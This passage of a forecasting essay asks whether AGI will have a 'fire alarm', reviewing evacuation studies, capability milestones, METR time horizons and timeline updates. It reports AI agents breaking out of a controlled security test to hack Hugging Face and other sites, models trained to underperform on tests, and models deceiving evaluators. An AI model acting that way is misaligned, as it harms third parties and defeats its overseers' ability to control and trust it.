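Her first objection is that fire alarms don't reliably work this way even for fires. She mentions a 1979 fire in a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people. All ten were in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and alarms. If people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, hearing one can't make it common knowledge that everyone considers leaving acceptable. People also don't know what probability of fire an alarm implies.

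An experiment by Kinateder and Warren (2016) supports her. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, they set off a fire alarm while 150 participants worked on a fake image-matching task. Some participants were alone, some were beside a person who ignored the alarm, and some were beside a person who left. Half were in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it.

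| Condition | Left, both settings | Left, real room only |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 26 of 50 | 17 of 25 |
| Beside someone who stayed | 9 of 50 | 3 of 25 |
| Beside someone who left | 38 of 50 | 23 of 25 |

If the alarm had made it socially safe to leave, one calm companion should not have mattered so much. In the real room, a calm companion cut the share of participants who left from 68% to 12%, while seeing someone leave raised it to 92% (percentages calculated from the odds that Kinateder and Warren report). The participants were mostly young adults in a university laboratory with no smoke, so people may behave differently in real fires. But *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of fire research, also describes cinema studies in which people who stayed put could stop others from leaving.

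Grace thinks alarms help by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise, and giving cautious people something to point to besides their own judgment. Grace also thinks people in schools and dormitories leave largely because somebody in authority will be annoyed if they don't. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes an experiment that seems to fit this. Bus passengers stayed in their seats when they saw smoke, and became alarmed but still stayed when a siren sounded. The first nine left after a recorded voice told them to go to the nearest exit, but that was only 14 seconds after the siren, so some might have left anyway.

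She also questions whether embarrassment about fear is the main problem. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard someone having a seizure in another room. They were less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though the others couldn't see what they did. Diffusion of responsibility explains this more easily than fear of looking foolish. In the smoke experiment, people who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly.

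People also hesitate in groups when there is nothing to fear. Grace's examples include hesitating to correct a professor's equation or to leave a room to collect hundred-dollar bills falling outside. She calls people in this state "groupstruck" and suspects that they often dislike standing out or seeming to claim the right to lead. Saying "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person" on the way out should make leaving easier if people worry about seeming to give orders, but harder if they are ashamed of being afraid. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

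Groups do sometimes act in emergencies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis which found that the presence of others doesn't reduce helping in violent or dangerous emergencies and can increase it. It also cites CCTV footage from three countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten violent or aggressive incidents. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* makes only the weaker claim that other bystanders have less effect when a situation seems dangerous. This research is about helping victims rather than escaping, but it suggests that groups respond better when the danger is obvious. That gives Yudkowsky some support, because he expects the signs of AGI to remain ambiguous.

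### Concern that grows by degrees

In Grace's alternative to the fire alarm, people gradually share their impressions. One person casually asks whether anyone can smell something. Another says it might be smoke, a third goes to look, and the group becomes either more worried or less. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Each person who voices a concern makes it easier for the next person to do so, and a small group of worried people can support each other enough to ignore everyone else's laughter.

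She gives several examples of people acting on risks without an alarm. Some scientists were already worried about the ozone layer when a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory that it was being depleted, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Worries about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, began with a few people and grew until scientists held a conference on it at Asilomar, though others still objected. Concern about climate change also spread without any single event that convinced everyone. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, which the whole world heard about, didn't produce immediate agreement on how to respond. Japan still had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

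These cases show that a society can act on disputed evidence, but not how often it acts in time, because Grace chose risks that did attract attention and a neglected risk would be harder to remember. She is also less hopeful about AI than her general argument might suggest, and says in a footnote that she suspects the coordinated response to AI will come too late.

The two writers therefore give different advice. Yudkowsky tells people to act now, because they will feel uncertain however close AGI gets. He borrows the AI researcher Stuart Russell's comparison that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start preparing immediately. Grace thinks the absence of an alarm is a poor reason for people to start work on a risk they don't otherwise find convincing. She wants them to judge the present evidence, ask whether social pressure has made them too relaxed,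 and adjust if it has. On either view, someone who already thinks AGI is likely within thirty years and alignment will take decades has reason to start now.

### Designing an alarm in advance

Grace points out that people designed fire alarms, set their sensitivity and decided what everyone should do when they ring. She suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks that leave little room for personal judgment, getting respected authorities to agree on the precautions each one requires, and publishing how far current systems are from reaching them. She recommends making these rules well beforehand, because writing a cautious policy for a future emergency doesn't make anyone look frightened. She also suggests that AI companies have an equivalent of fire wardens, with the authority to make others put a project aside.

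People also need to practise responding to an agreed trigger. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that people leave when they hear an alarm partly because schools have trained them to since childhood. But too many drills can teach people to ignore alarms. A later contributor to LessWrong suggested practising something different in each drill and having several levels of alarm, with AGI research halting only at the most serious level. An AI alarm could also use several kinds of measurement in case one misses the danger, just as some smoke detectors combine two types of sensor.

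Unlike most people with a smoke detector at home, AI developers also have a reason to keep the alarm from going off. A company that must stop work above a certain test score may keep its models just below that score or train them to do badly on the test. The contributor compared this to smoke detectors in aircraft toilets, which have to catch people who smoke deliberately and which US law forbids passengers to disable.

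Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could propose a convincing alarm. He expected any two proposals to rely on different signs, and thought that any work worth doing after the alarm would be worth starting before it. Others have since tried to propose one, including Peter McCluskey, who listed possible alarm events. A designed alarm avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection because people can agree on what to do after a milestone without agreeing on what it proves.

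They would still have to accept many false alarms. In the first forecaster's example, the milestone has a 66% chance of occurring, and if it does, there is a 73% chance that AGI won't arrive within five years. That might be acceptable if the alarm only required an outside inspection of the most advanced models, but few governments or companies would agree beforehand to stop all AI research on the same evidence.

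### Whether a market price could be the alarm

A prediction market might seem to work as a fire alarm because anyone can look up the price and knows that others can too. A cautious person can then cite the price instead of defending a private hunch. Yudkowsky and Grace each make an argument that applies to market prices, though neither discusses them.

Grace makes most of the case in favour. She recommends collecting evidence that people can cite, such as survey results in which the median machine-learning researcher gave advanced AI about a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome like human extinction. She also imagines an alarm triggered by a measure of risk that "needn't be accurate at all", provided people agreed beforehand to act on it. That measure could be a market price. For example, governments might agree to require outside inspections if the price of a contract on "AGI within five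 years" stayed above 50 cents for a month.

In his essay, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth gives AGI a 50% chance within a certain number of years and agrees on the right policy at that probability. A market price doesn't establish which policy is right. It may not even produce agreement on the probability, because everyone can know that a share costs 50 cents while many think the traders are wrong or the resolution criteria are bad. The 15-year jump in Manifold's AGI clock gave them good reason to doubt the price.

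Prices also tend to move in small steps. A rise from 48 to 51 cents gives people little reason to change their plans, unless a rule makes 50 cents a threshold. If crossing that threshold triggered inspections, companies that wanted to avoid them would have a reason to sell shares to keep the price at 49. Traders who thought AGI was more likely than that could buy those shares, but they would be limited by how much money they had and how long they were willing to wait for a payout.

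## Whether capability milestones have predicted what they were meant to predict

Researchers have proposed signs of general intelligence since the 1950s, and AI systems have now shown most of them. Yudkowsky argues that the first impressive tasks AI masters tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. If he is right, forecasters can correctly predict when AI will reach a milestone and still be wrong about what reaching it means.

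### From chess to the Mathematical Olympiad

Computers mastered chess without the general intelligence that some researchers had expected it to require. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, suggested that anyone who built a good chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thinking. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second on specialised hardware, and it could do nothing else. Hofstadter had decided a year earlier, when Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, that a machine could play chess without deep thought. Russell and Norvig's extrapolation of chess ratings had given the right date for the 1997 win.

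Some people then turned to Go as a milestone, which has far too many possible moves for Deep Blue's approach. In 1997 the *New York Times* suggested that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was approaching real intelligence, and an astrophysicist told the paper that this might take a hundred years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later, in 2016, with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against themselves. A successor used one method to teach itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, so this milestone was better evidence of general methods than Deep Blue's win, although the successor was still limited to board games.

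The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2011 because he thought that answering its questions would require common sense. By 2019, language models trained to predict text and then tuned on similar puzzles were scoring above 90%. Two researchers who had developed the challenge with Levesque later co-wrote a paper accepting that models had beaten it, but not that they had acquired common sense.

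Alan Turing's own forecast was modest. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of conversation. GPT-4.5 easily met that standard in 2025. By then most of the debate was about longer tests with expert judges, which Turing's forecast didn't cover.

In July 2025, sooner than many forecasters had expected, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, writing proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's silver-level system had needed people to translate the problems into a formal language. This milestone did have predictive value, because AI was soon contributing to research mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings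 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the summer of 2026, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

### Two tests that AI nearly completed in 2026

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. At the time, the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. Epoch added an even harder level, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5% on it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

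The 5% score is for the original 50 Tier 4 problems, and the 97.6% score is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch's update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so correct answers could have been marked wrong on the original test. The corrections can't account for most of the rise, but they make the exact size of the improvement uncertain.

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns something new. François Chollet, who published the first version in 2019, wanted puzzles that a system couldn't solve by memorising answers. In December 2024 an OpenAI model scored 87.5% on that version using a very large amount of computing power, and Chollet said that passing the test did not amount to AGI. A harder version followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.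 People can solve every game, but the best model that month scored 0.50%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it keep notes. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Without extended reasoning, Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the second. In July, OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by turning on similar features.

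Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. A forecasting question about whether a model would reach 90% by the end of 2026 would have resolved differently depending on which harness its criteria named.

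With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This also contradicted ARC Prize's own expectation that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more moves than people, because they would have to explore more.

Reactions to these results varied. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might later date AGI's creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, posted that AGI had arrived. *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, a contributor article in Entrepreneur that quotes Huang, says that OpenAI itself never claimed this, though Brockman came close. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of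 the real world.

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. That makes success a requirement for AGI without making it proof. Suppose an observer gives a new model a 10% chance of being AGI, and thinks that a model that isn't AGI would solve the test half the time. If the model solves it, the observer's estimate rises to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 18%.

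If it fails, the estimate falls to zero. On these assumptions, Astra's score of 62.7% is evidence that it is not AGI, and even a perfect score would have been only weak evidence that it is.

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), published on October 28, still reported the two September scores. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi, lists launch charts that include neither ARC-AGI-3 nor FrontierMath, which would make sense if those tests no longer separate the top models. Zvi considers the new model extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what its user wants.

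### Two forecasts that moved in opposite directions

Metaculus' median date for "weakly general AI" moved later, from April 2027 to August 2028. Meanwhile, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group run by Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its date for an *automated coder* earlier. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that the leading AI company would choose over its human software engineers if it could keep only one or the other for coding. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

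AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a model, released in December 2025, that put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Progress that year had disappointed some people who expected a sudden acceleration. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought AI might reach a 50% success rate on eight-hour programming tasks by August 2025, but progress had been only somewhat faster than usual.

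By the summer of 2026, the Metaculus and AI Futures dates were also close together, both in 2028. Someone could believe both, but their order looks strange, because a system with good SAT mathematics and common sense ought to be much easier to build than one that replaces a company's software engineers.

The weaker question's odd criteria probably explain much of this. Between the end of October 2025 and late July 2026, its median moved later, from October 2027 to August 2028, while the stronger question's median moved earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032. If Metaculus forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI in general, both medians should have moved later. The Atari game and the defunct Loebner Prize appear only in the weaker question, so they are likely causes.

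The weaker question's median was about two years away at both the start and the end of those nine months. This resembles the die example, in which the expected wait never gets shorter. A constant 29% chance of resolution each year would keep the median at two years, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A constant chance would be strange if general AI progress were the main obstacle, given how fast test scores were rising, but reasonable if resolution mostly depends on somebody training a system on an old video game.

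Settlement rules may also have contributed. Some forecasters may think AI could already pass the required Turing test but expect Metaculus' administrators to wait for a formal one. Readers can't distinguish this belief from doubts about the Atari game by looking at the median. However, the stronger question also requires a Turing test and a ruling from Metaculus, so settlement problems alone don't easily explain why the two medians moved in opposite directions.

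People also disagree about AI progress itself. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Comparing how people interpret a single measure, such as METR's time horizon, shows this disagreement better than comparing the two Metaculus medians, which also depend on the peculiarities of their questions.

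### From test tasks to an automated coder

METR's measure begins with people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed experts on a set of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. They fitted a curve to each model's results, since success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the capability index. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as h.

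METR's January 2026 table listed a 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported only "at least 16 hours", because METR's tasks were too short to measure anything longer reliably. These horizons don't measure how long a model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job.

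AI Futures uses the trend in METR's 80% horizons to estimate how much *effective compute*, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, an automated coder will need. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes AI Futures calling METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. But forecasters who use it must choose what horizon an automated coder would have. Kokotajlo first chose three years, then cut this to one year in April because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

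A simplified calculation shows how much this decision matters. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years then takes 12.6 doublings, and reaching one year takes 11. Kokotajlo also changed his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR had updated its data. The time needed would be

three years, doubling every 5.5 months: 69 months
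three years, doubling every 4 months: 50 months
one year, doubling every 4 months: 44 months.

The faster trend makes the date 19 months earlier, and the lower requirement makes it another six months earlier. (AI Futures' model gives earlier dates than these because it allows growth to speed up.) New measurements partly support the first change, but the second is a judgment about what the measurements mean. In terms of the earlier milestone formula, Kokotajlo changed P(E|M), the chance of the event if the milestone happens.

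Opus 4.6 can support both changes without double counting, because its time horizon is evidence about the trend and its usefulness at work is evidence about how well a given horizon translates into real coding. But someone excited about a new model could easily let the same impression influence both.

By August the group thought the method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. A model might complete test tasks of any length and still be unable to replace engineers if engineers' jobs involve things the tests leave out. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously.

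They therefore added two other anchors. One is *coding uplift*, or how much faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group extrapolates from the doubling time of uplift minus 1. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift will be 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. Someone still has to decide what uplift an automated coder would provide, but in this example, choosing 9 instead of 5 makes the forecast date only six months later.

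The other anchor is revenue, which reflects what customers will pay for AI outside a test but also depends on prices, competition and how quickly businesses adopt new products. Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift, which is closer to the event they want to forecast. However, they depend on AI companies to measure it, and engineers may overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

### The November revision

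These improvements did not prevent a surprise three months later. On November 5, METR published a report on Anthropic, where four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving AI about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, probably by taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Their August model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

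All the forecasters in the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is harder to reach than an automated coder, because a company would have to prefer using only AI researchers to using the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

The dates from the group's new methods still depend heavily on the choice of anchor. Extending the trend in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027. Keeping only the runs of the August model that match the 1.7 speed-up gives February 2027. Those runs are a small and unusual share of the output of a model that had just failed an important test, and the group could not firmly explain the failure. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2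 in May makes the date later.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted the most important parts as commercially sensitive, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and a company co-founder said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Estimates of the pace of progress come from scores on well-specified tests. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models had been rising about twice as fast as before on Epoch's capability index since October 2025. If the index's scale is faulty, as its critics argue, the apparent doubling in pace could be partly a measurement problem.

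Zvi wasn't surprised by the report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and argues that many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier. Before the report, he and AI Futures had seen much of the same public evidence.

### Test scores and research work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart and AI Futures' forecasts greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can do. He bases this on company data about how employees use AI. He also points out that test designers need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work.

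OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has some of the best public data on whether capability milestones have predicted what they were meant to predict. The company estimates how often its AI agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On this evidence, OpenAI's agents in October succeeded about half the time on tasks of no more than four hours, while in the spring METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and standards of success all differ. Still, it supports Naam's view that test horizons are too long to apply directly to research.

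Naam's claim that growth was slow is less convincing when applied to all the data. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Naam focuses on the length at which they succeed 80% of the time, which he finds grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. Both results would occur if agents were getting better at long tasks but still failing at many short ones. Reliability on short tasks matters more for replacing an engineer, because someone has to find and fix the failures.

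The two sides also look at different companies. METR's November report is about Anthropic, while Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google and says that Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data. Some of their disagreement could disappear if all three companies published the same measurements.

METR has started to test the kind of work that critics say its tests leave out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report from *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential progress on some capabilities but weaker results where success depends on judgment. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than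 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A milestone is therefore most informative about similar work. Olympiad gold came about a year before AI contributions to research mathematics, and both involve proofs that others can check. But GPT-5.6 Sol could solve an open problem in mathematics but scored 7.8% on unfamiliar games with the standard harness. Even within AI research, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

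How a system reaches a milestone also affects what the milestone predicts. Deep Blue's victory was almost no evidence about other tasks because the machine was built for chess, but a general model that passes a new test without special training has probably improved at other things too. Forecasters can account for this in their resolution criteria by excluding systems trained for the test and specifying the harness. They will probably also need to replace the test soon, since Sarma and colleagues find that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years.

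A better milestone for forecasting an automated coder might be an 80% success rate on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks. The rate was 35% in October. Reaching 80% would be hard with a trick that works only on a test. But OpenAI chooses the tasks, estimates the success rate and decides whether to publish it, so a forecaster would also have to predict what the company will do.

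## Whether warning events have produced a shared response

People who hope for a fire alarm often expect it to come from an accident or an attack rather than a test score. Several such incidents happened in 2026, after forecasters had put probabilities on events of this kind.

The best-known warning event is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled security test and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither company knew about the attack at first. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that by October, agents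 from major companies had breached the websites of private firms, research institutions and several government agencies.

### Marking McCluskey's scenarios

In *AI fire alarm scenarios*, McCluskey (2021) described ways people might notice, or fail to notice, that AI was transforming the world. He counted an event as a fire alarm if it would make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, the author of a book on AI alignment, sounded at the time. He gave each scenario a probability, but said he had made the numbers up and wouldn't defend them. The probabilities add up to more than 100% because the scenarios can overlap.

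| Scenario | McCluskey's probabilities | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers come to agree that AI is a near-term risk | 15% alarm | More concern, no consensus |
| An AI company spends about $100 billion on computing in a year | 20% valid alarm, 10% false alarm | Spending probably reached, no alarm |
| Self-spreading software causes serious damage | 10% alarm, 60% damage without an alarm about AI | No clear case |
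| AI assistants or employees misbehave conspicuously | 30% alarm, 30% publicity without a clear alarm | Publicity, alarm disputed |

The spending scenario is the easiest to check. SiliconANGLE reported in July that Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, planned capital spending of $195–205 billion for 2026. Some of that pays for buildings and for cloud customers' computing, so the total doesn't prove that DeepMind had $100 billion to spend. McCluskey distinguished valid alarms from false ones because large investments might excite people long before AGI was close, but nobody can tell the two apart until AGI arrives or many years pass without it.

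The software scenario is harder to score, because it involved a program that copied itself from machine to machine, while the July attack involved agents breaking into other systems. McCluskey also expected people to blame the humans who wrote such software, but in 2026 much of the attention went to the agents and the companies that built them.

For misbehaving assistants, McCluskey borrowed a prediction from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI employees to embezzle money and AI assistants to threaten their users, with "periodic high-profile blow-ups". The July attack resembles this more than it resembles a computer worm. McCluskey's figures leave 40% for neither an alarm nor much publicity. If the right answer is publicity without an alarm, his Brier score is

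(0 − 0.3)² + (1 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.74.

His score of 0.74 is slightly worse than the 0.67 he would have scored by giving each outcome a one-third probability. It would be the same if the incidents did cause an alarm, because he gave both outcomes 30%. The score is provisional because he set no deadline and a later incident could still cause an alarm. He also expected spectacular failures by AI employees to come too close to human-level AI to give much warning, which can be confirmed only once we know when AGI arrived.

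### How worried researchers are

Nobody measured how worried Christian sounded in 2021, so the 90% test needs a substitute measure. Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter preferred to keep the current pace. If everyone who wanted a slowdown or pause counts as worried enough, the total is about 55%.

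Cybernews also asked a looser question: whether AI that can improve itself might plausibly become a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 7.8% answered that this was not plausible at all, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Someone could cite the other 92% as a fire alarm, but that group includes people who considered the risk unlikely or had no opinion. Nearly half of the respondents (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

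Much of the concern also predates the incidents. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and that 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all", but the survey question also covered outcomes short of extinction. In Cybernews' survey, conducted after the attack, just over 40% put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more.

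This comparison provides no evidence that the incidents made researchers more worried, but it is weak. Cybernews asked a different question, and its small sample gives the 40% figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points. AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. A third survey suggests concern was already high. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts consulted in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. The definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, so it didn't require mass deaths.

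McCluskey's expert-opinion scenario also required growing agreement that AI would surpass people in the 2030s. Between AI Impacts' last two surveys, the median date by which respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2047 to 2042. In October 2026, 22% of Cybernews' respondents thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough.

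### Two warning shots with written criteria

The conditional trees study offers more exact tests. McCaslin and colleagues' criteria for "administrative disempowerment" by 2030 cover not only frozen assets and lost votes but also restricting the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents, or the internet access of more than 10% of its population, for at least three months. The 2026 incidents fell far short of these thresholds, since the agents broke into computer systems but there is no evidence that they locked millions of people out of anything.

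A Yes resolution might not be alarming either. McCaslin and colleagues mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over suspected financial crime. That would be about 1.2% of the population if every account belonged to a different person. If banks handed such decisions to AI and the accounts stayed frozen for a year, routine fraud checks could resolve the question to Yes. The expert who suggested the milestone had also wanted it to require an inadequate response, but the final criteria left this out.

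The "power-seeking behaviour" question is much closer to resolving to Yes. It does so if, by 2050, developers try to "disable or destroy" an AI system of their own that cost at least $5 million, after it shows one of seven behaviours, including "Autonomously engages in hacking/cyber attacks". The July attack seems to fit that description, and $5 million is a low threshold for a leading company's model.

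The remaining dispute is over what OpenAI did next. It moved to contain the agents, but the underlying model can still run again after they are stopped. The answer could be Yes if "AI system" means that group of agents. If it means the model, a Yes would require evidence that OpenAI had withdrawn or deleted it. OpenAI shelved the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but this doesn't settle the dispute because a company can keep running an unreleased model internally.

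McCaslin and colleagues did not name a judge for either question, though they required expert panels for some of their other questions. The same question could therefore resolve differently on Metaculus and Manifold, where different people decide the outcome.

Even an undisputed Yes would leave forecasters far apart. Multiplying each group's average forecast of extinction by its relative risk for this question gives

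experts: 16.8% × 1.4 ≈ 24%
superforecasters: 0.25% × 2.4 = 0.6%.

The experts' figure would still be about 40 times the superforecasters'. These are rough averages from small groups, but they suggest people could agree that a warning shot had happened and still disagree about whether to be alarmed.

A third question, on deceptive behaviour, shows how easy it can be to meet written criteria. One way for it to resolve to Yes by 2030 is for a top AI company to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems acted deceptively. TVW describes reports of models trying to deceive evaluators in simulations, and a report like that from a leading developer would be enough. The expert's original idea was much narrower, requiring a system already in use to do something bad or deceptive and investigators to conclude that it wasn't a mistake.

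### What companies and governments did

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said they were acting because companies might be close to automating AI research, and they didn't mention the Hugging Face attack. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm would provide this kind of common knowledge.

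The companies also interrupted some of their own work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote at the end of that month that it had halted some security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It also postponed its stock market listing, according to Pointer. But by late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

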